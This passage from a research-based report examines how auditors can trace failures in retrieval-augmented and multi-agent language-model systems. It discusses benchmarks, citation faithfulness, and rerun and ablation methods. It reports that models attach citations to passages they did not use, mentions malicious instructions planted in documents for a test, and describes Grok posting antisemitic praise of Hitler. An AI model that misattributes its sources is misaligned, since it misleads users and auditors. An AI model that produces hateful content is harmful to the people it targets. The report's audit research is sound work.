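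The researchers also warn against counting only the runs that appear in the log. If an auditor expects two records and one is missing, the other can pass the check and produce a success rate of 100%. They recommend setting the list of expected records in advance, so that a missing one counts as unverifiable instead of being left out of the total.

### Longer runs with several agents

The pipelines discussed so far have at most five stages, in a fixed order. In a multi-agent system, several language-model agents with different roles work on a task together, and each may act many times. For example, an orchestrator might make a plan, send one agent to search the web and another to read a file, and then change the plan. To locate a failure, an auditor has to identify both the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive mistake.

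In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call an agent's mistaken action at a given step decisive if replacing it with a correct one, and letting the later steps follow correctly from it, would have turned the failed run into a success. If there are several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 systems. Three experts labelled them by reading the logs and discussing the difficult cases, so the labels are informed guesses about what a correction would have achieved. The labelling took a total of 84 hours, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

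The researchers then had GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, do the same job. It named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It was better at finding the step when it read the log one step at a time, but still found it in only 14.2% of cases. Averaging the paper's figures in the same way gives about 12% for random guessing.

One explanation is that these logs contained what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably traced from such logs. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems, whose logs also record each component's full input, the agents' settings and the system's design. The table gives the results for a model that could search the log and knew the correct answer to the task.

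| What the model could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full log and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Auditors often don't know the correct answer to the task. Without it, accuracy with the full log fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. The models in these experiments, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are older than the best ones available in late 2026, so current models may do better. Specialised training may also help. Chen and colleagues cite AgenTracer, a small model trained to locate failures, as evidence that such models can outperform larger general ones. The survey by Wang and colleagues includes TRAIL, another project on finding errors in recorded runs, but they found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain of evidence and events in a run.

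The step is harder to identify than the agent partly because there are more candidates. Magentic-One, a system that appears in both benchmarks, has five agents, but its runs in TraceElephant averaged 29 calls to a language model. Some of its logs in Who&When had more than 90 steps, and on those, accuracy for the step fell to nearly zero. An auditor can also often guess the agent from its role. If the answer depends on a misread web page, the agent that browses the web is probably responsible, but if it visited 15 pages, the auditor needs to know its input at each visit to tell which one went wrong. This may be why leaving the inputs out of the log reduced accuracy for the step much more than accuracy for the agent.

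Early mistakes are particularly hard to find because they may look reasonable until much later. For example, a poor plan may lead to 20 sensible steps before anything visibly fails. In Magentic-One's runs, the model found the decisive step 52% of the time when it was in the last third of the run, but only 8% when it was in the first third.

Chen and colleagues' expert annotators, working independently, agreed less on which step caused a failure (0.64) than on which agent did (0.72), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The right answer also depends on how the decisive mistake is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 3 and a fact-checking agent approves it at step 5. Zhang and colleagues' definition places the decisive mistake at step 3, because correcting it would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues would choose step 5, because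 the run could still have recovered until the checker approved the invented fact. An auditor has to choose between these definitions before assigning responsibility, and a more detailed log would not make that choice easier.

The results are more useful when an auditor looks at many failures together. On Magentic-One's logs in Who&When, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent most often responsible for failures, although they were frequently wrong about individual runs. A firm could use this result to decide which agent to repair first, but someone harmed by a single run would learn much less from it.

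## Do citations show what an answer was based on?

Many RAG systems put citations in their answers, but a citation doesn't establish that a statement was based on the cited passage, though readers tend to assume it does. Suppose the benefits assistant had replied "12 weeks [B]". The log would show that the retriever found passage B and that the generator received it, and comparing the texts would show that the passage supports the reply. As with the feedback stage's remark about passage B, this would not establish that the generator used the passage rather than its memory, meaning the information that training stored in its weights. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about accuracy scores, that a correct answer doesn't show whether the model took it from the retrieved text or recited it from memory.

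More detailed citations would not establish what an answer was based on. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that AI research assistants should link every key claim to specific evidence, because a log of their actions is not enough. Such links would make it quicker to check whether the evidence supports a claim, but they could still point to a passage that the model never used.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

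The standard definitions come from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The document was among those the system retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

A faithful citation is therefore always correct, but a correct citation may not be faithful. Wallat and colleagues focused mainly on post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and then attaches a document that seems to fit. Suppose a model states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that supports this. If the model took the answer from that document, the citation is faithful. If it already had the answer and looked for a match, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The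 reader sees the same sentence and citation in both cases.

The order of the stages sometimes shows that an answer wasn't based on the documents it cites. Some systems write the whole answer before searching for documents to cite, so those documents can't have influenced it. An auditor could see this from the timestamps in the log. It is harder to tell what an answer was based on when the model receives the passages first and writes the citations along with the answer.

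Published citation scores usually measure whether the cited page supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which the share of supporting citations ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In another benchmark, the best system scored 65% on citation quality. A system could score 100% on such a test even if it answered every question from memory.

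### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that irrelevant text should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained for RAG:

1. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited its sources.
2. The researchers copied a cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, and added it to a different passage. A typical phrase was "Emperor penguin", which states no fact by itself.
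3. They ran the model again and checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the original answer had cited it for something else. These percentages exclude the roughly one third of cases in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

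The study had no control condition, so it doesn't show how often the model would have cited those passages without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one. They used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 7 billion parameters. It had to end each sentence with exactly one citation. The researchers took four consecutive words from a sentence, added them to a passage that the answer had not cited, and ran the model again. Then they found the most similar sentence in the new answer and checked its citation. Their measure subtracts the control rate:

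attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | words not planted)

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

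| Dataset | Sentences tested | Citation moved to the altered passage | Control | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 371 | 52 | 0 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 319 | 29 | 0 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 433 | 64 | 0 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 864 | 25 | 0 | 2.9% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages. RAGTruth uses other web pages and its answers are longer, but the researchers can't tell whether either difference explains its low rate. There is also no single explanation for the gap between 14% here and 57% in the earlier study, since the two studies used different models, chose the planted words differently and counted different cases.

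The control rate had to be zero, because the prompt without the planted words is identical to the original. The model always picked the most likely next token, so it would write the same answer again, and that answer did not cite the passage for the sentence in question. The control therefore can't show whether the particular words mattered, and four unrelated words might also have moved some citations. Another version of the test provides some reassurance. When the researchers inserted a passage from a different question without planting anything in it, the models cited it in only 17 of 7,625 cases. But models are also less likely to cite a passage about an unrelated subject than one that the retriever found for the question.

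The control made the biggest difference when the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The new answers cited that passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases, compared with 100% without the planted words. When the researchers counted only the citation on the matching sentence, the attributable rate was between 11% and 20%.

### Training on correct answers

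Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct. A model trained to find correct answers in documents might also learn to cite the right documents.

The agents showed no measurable improvement over the original model. Search-R1's attributable rate differed from the original model's by −1.2 to +4.3 percentage points across the four datasets, and ReSearch's by −1.6 to +0.8, but none of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search did slightly worse than the original model on all four datasets, but only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth was significant. These results are not very surprising, because the reward did not depend on which passage an agent cited.

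The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so a small improvement may have gone unnoticed. The agents were trained to run their own searches but had to answer from five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, possibly because it would normally have searched again. The results might differ for agents that can search, for larger models, or with another prompt.

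### What a moved citation proves

After the citation moved to the cartoon, it no longer pointed to a passage that answered the question. Four stray words can redirect the citation, so it is poor evidence of where the answer came from.

But this does not prove that the answer came from memory, because the article about Ledger was in the prompt both times. The model may have taken the answer from that article and then chosen the wrong citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that citing the cartoon passage could count as following instructions. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and after the planting that passage contained some of the answer's words. They have not checked by hand how often this explanation fits.

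A citation that stays in place doesn't prove faithfulness either. A model could answer from memory and then always cite a passage whose meaning matches its answer. It would pass the planting test, but none of its citations would be faithful.

Wallat and colleagues recognise a related problem with their method. It assumes that the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, and they think checking this would require examining the model's internal states.

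### How models choose what to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined those internal states in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. They gave it the same question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an unrelated one. They then copied some of the model's activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed its preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence. This technique is called activation patching. If copying an activation from the relevant run makes the model more inclined to cite in the unrelated run, that activation probably contributes to the decision.

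Many components of the model contributed to its citations. Some early ones seemed to match a name in the document, such as "Uganda", with the same name in the question. Changing the activation at the name in the question was enough to restore or prevent a citation. The activations at the answer itself were not among the most important. Amplifying certain components made the model add more than 90% of the citations it had missed, while its answers stayed almost equally accurate.

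These results suggest that the model may decide whether to cite in a process that runs alongside answering and depends on fairly superficial cues. That would explain why a few planted words can move a citation. However, the researchers identified these components in one model with one document at a time, and they did not trace how the model produces its answers, so citing and answering may overlap more than the results suggest. A customer of a hosted model couldn't repeat the study, because it requires white-box access.

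Superficial features also affect citations in a much larger commercial model. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 search the web and answer everyday questions. They found 113 pairs of documents that another model judged to support the same fact, and a human reviewer later confirmed 103 of them. For each pair, they prepared one document in two formats, plain paragraphs and headings with lists, and had GPT-5.4 write the answer again with the rest of the record unchanged.

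The structured version received an average of 0.5 more citations per answer, with no increase in the total number of citations. The two versions also differed somewhat in wording, so layout may not fully explain the difference. The structured version was an estimated 4.5 percentage points more likely to be cited at all, but that could be due to chance.

The order of the search results had at most a modest effect on which documents GPT-5.4 cited. When the researchers swapped the two documents in a pair, the higher position raised the citation rate by 7.9 points, and in a follow-up test it made no difference on average. GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the documents that came first in the results and 42.8% of those that came fifth, but much of that gap is probably due to search engines tending to put better documents first.

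Chance also affected which documents were cited. When GPT-5.4 wrote an answer again from an identical record, its decision whether to cite a particular document changed 15% of the time. An auditor should therefore be careful about concluding anything from a missing citation, because the model may have left out a document that supported the answer equally well and might have cited it on another attempt. Selvam and Ghosh didn't measure which documents the model used, only which ones it cited.

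### Did the answer come from memory?

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested the source of the answer more directly by changing the facts in the passages. Suppose the passages give 1982 as the year of an event and the model answers "1982". The researchers replace 1982 with a false year throughout the passages and ask again. If the model gives the false year, its answer depends on the passages. If it still gives 1982, which no longer appears in the prompt, they conclude that the answer came from memory. They discarded between 19% and 24% of the cases because the new answer contained neither the original value nor the false one.

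By this measure, between 1.2% and 15.7% of answers came from memory, and Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate. Among five sizes of Qwen2.5, the rate was lowest for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and highest, at 13.3%, for the largest (14 billion). The trend might continue in larger models, but the researchers didn't test any. They also tested only answers that contained a number, usually a date.

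The measured rate of answering from memory depends on details of the test. In an early version, the researchers changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the correct year in a title. This roughly doubled the apparent rate. The rate also varies with how far the false year is from the correct one. For the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, it was 4.6% when the false year was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. In some of the answers that the test attributes to memory, the model may therefore have read the passage and rejected an implausible date. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave the date from the passage, stated the date it remembered, and said that the source seemed wrong.

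Citations did not show which answers came from memory. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory had a citation, close to the rate for other answers. A standard automatic check, in which a separate language model judges whether a passage supports a statement, was no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that checking whether the cited passage supports the answer can't detect answers from memory, because a model that answers from memory will cite a passage that agrees with its answer. That argument is convincing for ordinary runs, where the passage and the model's memory often agree, but their experiment doesn't demonstrate it. The altered passages contradicted the remembered answers, so a careful reader would have noticed that the cited passage gave a different year. At least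 part of the failure therefore lies with the automatic check.

The best detection methods compared the model's predictions with and without the passages. They required the probability of each token, which many commercial services don't provide, and at best 45% of the answers they flagged came from memory. Detection is difficult partly because a model may know an answer and still take it from the passages. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could give 220 of the answers without any passages, but in 191 of those cases it switched to the false value when the passages changed.

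In the parental-leave case, even if the generator could produce the twelve-week figure from its training alone, that would be only weak evidence that it did so here. An auditor with rerun access could change the figure in passage B to 13 and see whether the reply changed to "13 weeks". The auditor could also remove a passage, but that is a different test, and its result may not match the citations either. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), an answer's citations were all correct, but removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations.

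### The effect of instructions

How much a model relies on the passages also depends on its instructions. In an experiment from *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model was instructed to answer only from the passages provided, which were true but off topic. It declined to answer in all 147 runs. Without passages, and with a different instruction, it answered about 84% of the questions correctly. It had much of the knowledge it needed but followed the instruction not to use it.

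Whether a model relies on retrieved text or memory also depends on the task. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), models often follow the retrieved text when it conflicts with their memory if they are checking claims, but rely more on memory when answering common-sense questions. The paper also notes that such conflicts are rare in the documents real systems retrieve. Tests with altered passages therefore put models in a fairly unusual situation.

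Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measured the effect of instructions on 15 systems. They first asked each system the questions without any documents and noted which ones it answered correctly. Then they supplied evidence in which they had edited one statement to support a particular wrong answer. Their main measure is the misleading rate:

misleading rate = questions on which the system switched to the wrong answer / questions it had answered correctly without documents

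Each system received two versions of the instructions. The strict version told it to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. The soft version allowed it to rely on its own knowledge when that conflicted with the documents. The table gives the results for four systems on trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the edited statement.

| System | Misleading rate, strict | Misleading rate, soft |
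|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 22.7% |
| Search-R1 | 49.6% | 41.3% |

The strict instructions led to more wrong answers in every system. The average increase was between 10.9 and 13.5 percentage points on the three main datasets, and the pattern also held for medical exam questions in English and Chinese. The position of the false answer in the evidence had a smaller effect. With strict instructions, the average misleading rate on the trivia questions was 37.0% when the false answer appeared near the end, 31.4% near the beginning and 30.3% in the middle.

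A system that switched to the false answer had evidently used the document. When a system kept its original answer, it may have relied on memory or on other parts of the evidence, which the researchers left unchanged. Abbas and colleagues found that models followed altered passages much more often, but their study replaced the value everywhere and left out unclear answers, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable. RAG-Stress doesn't test citations, so it can't show how often GPT-5.6 or Claude cites a passage it didn't use.

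These results give an auditor reason to check the log for the generator's instructions before interpreting a citation. If the benefits assistant was instructed to follow the supplied policies even when they seemed wrong, passage B is a more plausible source of "12 weeks" than if the assistant was allowed to use its own knowledge.

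## Can rerunning the pipeline reveal causes?

Rerunning a pipeline with one input changed can show that the input causes a certain answer. It can also show how likely it is that the input made the difference in a particular logged run. The auditor has to keep everything else the same and do many runs, because a language model's answers vary by chance. Even then, the result doesn't show how the model got from the input to the answer.

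Reading a log can't replace such a test, however long the log is. Suppose the benefits assistant's log shows "12 weeks" far more often in runs with passage B in the prompt. Passage B may be the cause, or the retriever may find passage B mainly when employees mention 2023 in their questions, and that wording alone may push the generator towards the old figure. The log would look the same either way. In a rerun, the auditor decides whether passage B is in the prompt, so its presence no longer depends on how the employee phrased the question.

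### One hundred runs with passage B and one hundred without

In this invented test, the auditor copies the generator's complete prompt from the log and sends it to the same model 100 times. Of the 100 answers, 80 contain "12 weeks". The auditor then deletes passage B from the prompt and sends it another 100 times. This time, 10 answers contain "12 weeks".

effect of passage B = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70

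Another 200 runs would give slightly different numbers. The standard error measures how much the result would typically vary:

standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = √0.0025 = 0.05

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 0.60 to 0.80. With only 10 runs of each kind, it would extend from about 0.39 to 1, enough to show that passage B matters but not how much.

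The test also shows that the logged answer wasn't a fluke, which the log alone couldn't show, since four runs in five end the same way. The 10 answers of "12 weeks" without passage B suggest that the model sometimes gets the figure from its training data, because nothing else in the prompt contains it.

The 0.70 is a total effect, meaning the change in the output caused by a change in an input, by whatever route. Passage B might change the answer because the model copies its number, or because it makes the model give less weight to the newer policy. An auditor who runs many such tests can still miss some routes. Deleting a passage also shortens the prompt, which could itself affect the answer. An auditor can check for this by deleting an irrelevant passage of similar length, as Vohra and colleagues did, and seeing whether the answers change.

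The result can also depend on where the auditor makes the change. Deleting passage B from the prompt tests how that passage affects the generator's output. Deleting the 2023 policy from the database and rerunning the whole pipeline tests what would have happened if someone had removed the policy in time. In the second test, the retriever might return another passage instead, so the two effects could differ.

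### Was passage B necessary for the logged answer?

The effect of 0.70 describes what passage B does across many runs. An employee who acted on a wrong answer would want to know whether passage B caused the error in that particular run. The earlier example, with rates of 60 and 20 in 100, gave a range for the probability that it did, and the same reasoning gives a general formula.

Imagine that every run with passage B has a twin, which has the same random draws but no passage B in the prompt. There are four kinds of pair, and the letters stand for their shares of all pairs:

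| | Twin answers "12" | Twin answers something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run answers "12" | a | b | 0.80 |
| Run answers something else | c | d | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |

The tests give the totals but not the four shares, because nobody sees both members of a pair. The logged run answered "12", so it belongs to the top row. Passage B was necessary for that answer if the run's twin would have answered something else. The probability that it was necessary is called the probability of necessity (PN) and equals b / (a + b), or b / 0.80.

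The share a can't be larger than 0.10, because only 10% of the twins answer "12". It could be as small as 0. So b lies between 0.70 and 0.80, and PN lies between 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875 and 1. If p₁ is the rate with the passage and p₀ the rate without it, the general formula is:

max(0, (p₁ − p₀) / p₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀) / p₁)

The formula assumes that the logged run was an ordinary member of the group the auditor sampled, with the same prompt, model and settings. This fails if, say, the provider has changed the model since the logged run. The formula also assumes that passage B's presence in the logged run has no hidden connection with the random draws.

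If we also assume that adding passage B never turns a "12" into another answer, then c is 0, a is exactly 0.10, and the range for PN narrows to a single value, 0.875. This assumption is plausible because passage B contains the number 12, but the conflict between the two policies might occasionally make the model take the years into account and choose the new policy.

The lower limit of 0.875 is an estimate from 100 runs of each kind, and sampling error alone means the true lower limit could be anywhere from about 0.77 to 0.93. This whole range is well above one half, so the auditor could say that passage B was more likely than not necessary for the answer.

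### Two copies of the old policy

Now suppose the prompt also contained passage D, a second copy of the 2023 policy from another folder. The auditor tests all four combinations:

| In the prompt | "12 weeks" in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| B and D | 80 |
| D only | 78 |
| B only | 79 |
| Neither | 10 |

Removing passage B lowers the rate by 0.02 and removing passage D lowers it by 0.01, both well within sampling error. An auditor who removed one passage at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although removing both lowers the rate by 0.70. The passages are copies, so each is a backup for the other, as in the case of the second assassin.

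The PN formula gives a similarly odd result. For passage B alone, with p₁ = 0.80 and p₀ = 0.78, PN lies between 0.025 and 0.275, so passage B was probably not necessary for the logged answer, even though the two copies together probably were.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, can give each copy some credit. The auditor averages how much each passage adds to the rate over every order in which the passages could be added to the prompt. Passage B raises the rate from 0.10 to 0.79 if it is added before D, but only from 0.78 to 0.80 if it is added after.

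- Share of B = ½ × (0.79 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.78) = ½ × 0.69 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.355
- Share of D = ½ × (0.78 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.79) = ½ × 0.68 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.345

The shares add up to the joint effect of 0.70. With only 100 runs per combination, the difference between the shares is too small to distinguish from chance.

A Shapley share doesn't predict what a repair would achieve. Passage B's share is 0.355, but deleting it would lower the rate of wrong answers by only 0.02, and the firm has to delete both copies to solve the problem. The shares are more useful for finding which passages deserve attention. A log that stores a hash of each passage makes exact copies easy to find, but a reworded copy, which the hash wouldn't match, could also keep causing wrong answers after the original is deleted.

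Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Two passages have four combinations, but six have 64, which would take 6,400 runs at 100 runs per combination. If the auditor wants to know which of 98 sentences mattered, the number of combinations has 30 digits.

### Testing many sentences at once

An efficient alternative comes from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*. Their method looks for the text that caused a statement, whether or not it supports the statement, so it can also find a passage that the model misread. ContextCite works as follows:

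1. Divide the documents in the prompt into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of sources. A list v records the choice, with vᵢ = 1 if source i stays and vᵢ = 0 if it goes.
3. Calculate the probability f(v) that the model would write its original answer from what remains.
4. Repeat this for, say, 32 random selections.
5. Fit a simple equation that predicts the probability from the sources that stayed:

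ln( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The left side converts a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number of any size, which is easier to predict with a sum. The weight wᵢ is the score of source i. Thirty-two measurements would normally be too few to estimate 98 weights. However, the researchers found that most statements depend on only a few sources, so they used LASSO, a fitting method that sets most weights to zero unless the data clearly support a different value. In their example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 ablations (removals of part of the input to see how the output changes) were enough to find the two sentences among 98 that were mainly responsible for the answer. Removing the sentences one at a time would have taken 98.

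ContextCite also saves runs because the model calculates the probability of each token in the original answer instead of generating new answers. One calculation therefore gives the auditor a probability that they would otherwise have to estimate from 100 answers.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the highest-scoring sources and measured how much the probability of the original answer fell. With 32 ablations, ContextCite did at least as well as the alternatives, including scores based on similarity of meaning. Scores based on attention, the weights a model assigns to earlier tokens when generating the next one, did almost as well on Llama but poorly on Phi-3. In a separate test, the researchers hid malicious instructions in the documents, and ContextCite ranked them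 as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

The equation assumes that the effects of separate sources add up. In the Antarctica example they nearly did, but backups break this assumption. Fitting the equation to the four combinations of passages B and D, without LASSO, gives both passages nearly equal weights, much as the Shapley value does. But the fitted equation predicts "12 weeks" in 62% of runs with passage B alone (the real rate is 79%) and in 21% of runs with neither passage (the real rate is 10%). An auditor who finds two similar passages with high scores should therefore test them both together and separately.

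ContextCite needs new ablations for every answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) tries to avoid this with a method called AT2. A model has many attention heads, each of which distributes attention over the earlier text differently. When a model was asked for a player's shortest field goal, for example, one head focused on the three distances in the answer, while two others focused on seemingly unrelated text. AT2 uses ablations on a set of training examples to learn how much to rely on each head. It then scores the sources of any new answer with a weighted sum of the heads' attention, without further ablations.

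The researchers report that AT2 is about as accurate as methods that run ablations for every answer, and several times more efficient. It can also estimate which parts of a chain of thought influenced the final answer. However, it requires the attention weights, so an auditor needs white-box access. ContextCite needs only the probability of a given answer, but many commercial services don't provide that either. If the model also reasons before it answers, the probability of the answer depends on reasoning that the auditor can't see. In that case, the auditor has to return to counting answers over many runs.

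### What has to stay the same

A rerun is informative only if the auditor keeps fixed everything that the change doesn't affect and reruns every stage after the change. To test a rewritten query, for example, the auditor replaces the query and reruns the retriever, reranker and generator on the documents as they were on the day of the logged run.

| What to freeze | What could go wrong | What the auditor can do |
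|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider changes the model under the same name | Request a dated version and check which model responded |
| Document index | New or deleted documents change the search results | Use a saved copy, or reuse the logged passages |
| Prompts | Someone has edited the template | Use the complete prompt from the log |
| Tools | A web search or database returns newer information | Replay the logged result |
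| Settings | The service has new defaults or ignores a setting | Set every value and check that the model supports it |

Customers can't freeze a hosted model completely. OpenAI has supplied a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration behind an answer. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), the fingerprint changes often, and customers can use it to detect a change but not to restore an earlier configuration. If the logged answer came from a configuration that no longer exists, a rerun tests a somewhat different system.

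A log can also show a temperature of 0 for a run in which the model drew its tokens at random as usual. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on an economics exam, set the temperature to zero for every model. OpenAI's reasoning models, including the GPT-5 family, don't support that setting, but requests to them still succeeded because OpenRouter, an intermediary service, silently handled the unsupported value. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model also accepts a temperature setting but ignores it.

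When auditors can't prevent a change, they can at least make sure it affects both sides of a comparison equally. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with language models, ran the methods it compared on the same day, requested a fixed model version where the provider offered one, and repeated each test three times with different random draws. In the parental-leave case, the auditor should alternate between prompts with and without passage B. If all the runs without it came a week later, an update to the model could look like an effect of the passage.

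### Why identical requests get different answers

The same request may get different answers even with everything in the table frozen. This is intended at a temperature of 0.7, but it also happens often at temperature zero, where answers should be identical because the model always picks the most probable token. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared five answers to each prompt at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%.

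In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* offered an explanation, which much later work has built on, for why the same request can produce different answers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer may then change.

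An answer can depend on how busy the server was. The customer's log doesn't record that load, and the customer can't recreate it.

The lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix made the system slower. With a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

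A graphics processor does many calculations in parallel and may finish them in a random order. Many people had blamed this for the variation, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that it plays no part when a language model generates text, noting that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same hardware gives exactly the same result. Batches may not be the whole explanation, though. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports different answers on an Nvidia H100 even when the processor handled only one request at a time. Switching off one component of Nvidia's software removed the variation.

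These differences matter less to an auditor if they affect only the wording, but they can also change which function a model calls, and so what an agent does. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests in which a model had to choose a software function to call, and changing the batch altered the call in two of them.

Since 2025, researchers have worked mainly on producing identical answers with less slowdown. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Every request in a batch still had to use the slower method. In a test from *LLM-42* (2026), total output fell by 56% even though only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a reproducible answer. LLM-42 instead generates text the fast way, checks it, and redoes the parts that fail the check. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast calculations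 and controls the size and shape of the batches.

BlockLock protects only the requests that need reproducible answers, by keeping their place and dimensions in the batch fixed. In one of its two modes, it took 0.5% to 0.8% longer than ordinary batches and was more than twice as fast as the reproducible mode of vLLM, another widely used program. The guarantee holds only for a fixed batch size on the same hardware and software, and the researchers tested BlockLock on models with at most 14 billion parameters.

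Existing reproducible modes don't always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores that a model calculates for every possible next token, which is a stricter test than comparing answers. The tests varied the batch, the way the server split up the prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's reproducible mode gave identical scores in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, the reproducible modes of both vLLM and SGLang produced mismatches in every kind of test. The paper's own system, also called Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and the paper partly proves its reproducibility mathematically. However, it is slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang.

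With a system like this, an auditor could replay a logged run exactly. At temperature zero, one rerun without passage B would then show whether the passage was necessary for the logged answer. At temperature 0.7, the auditor could run the twin from the earlier table by removing passage B and reusing the same random numbers. The result would depend on how the software turns random numbers into tokens, though, so a range based on many runs is easier to defend. Only organisations that run their own models can install these tools, and *Belief-State Engine* notes that commercial services don't guarantee identical answers even at temperature zero.

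### How xAI traced Grok's offensive posts

xAI reported using ablation to explain a serious failure. On July 8, 2025, its chatbot Grok, which replies to users on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised a few days later in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI attributed the posts to a software update that added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and was live for 16 hours.

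xAI "conducted multiple ablations and experiments" to find the words responsible, according to the part of its statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The company identified three instructions to Grok: to speak bluntly without fear of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human in an engaging way. xAI concluded that these instructions had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hateful views already in a thread.

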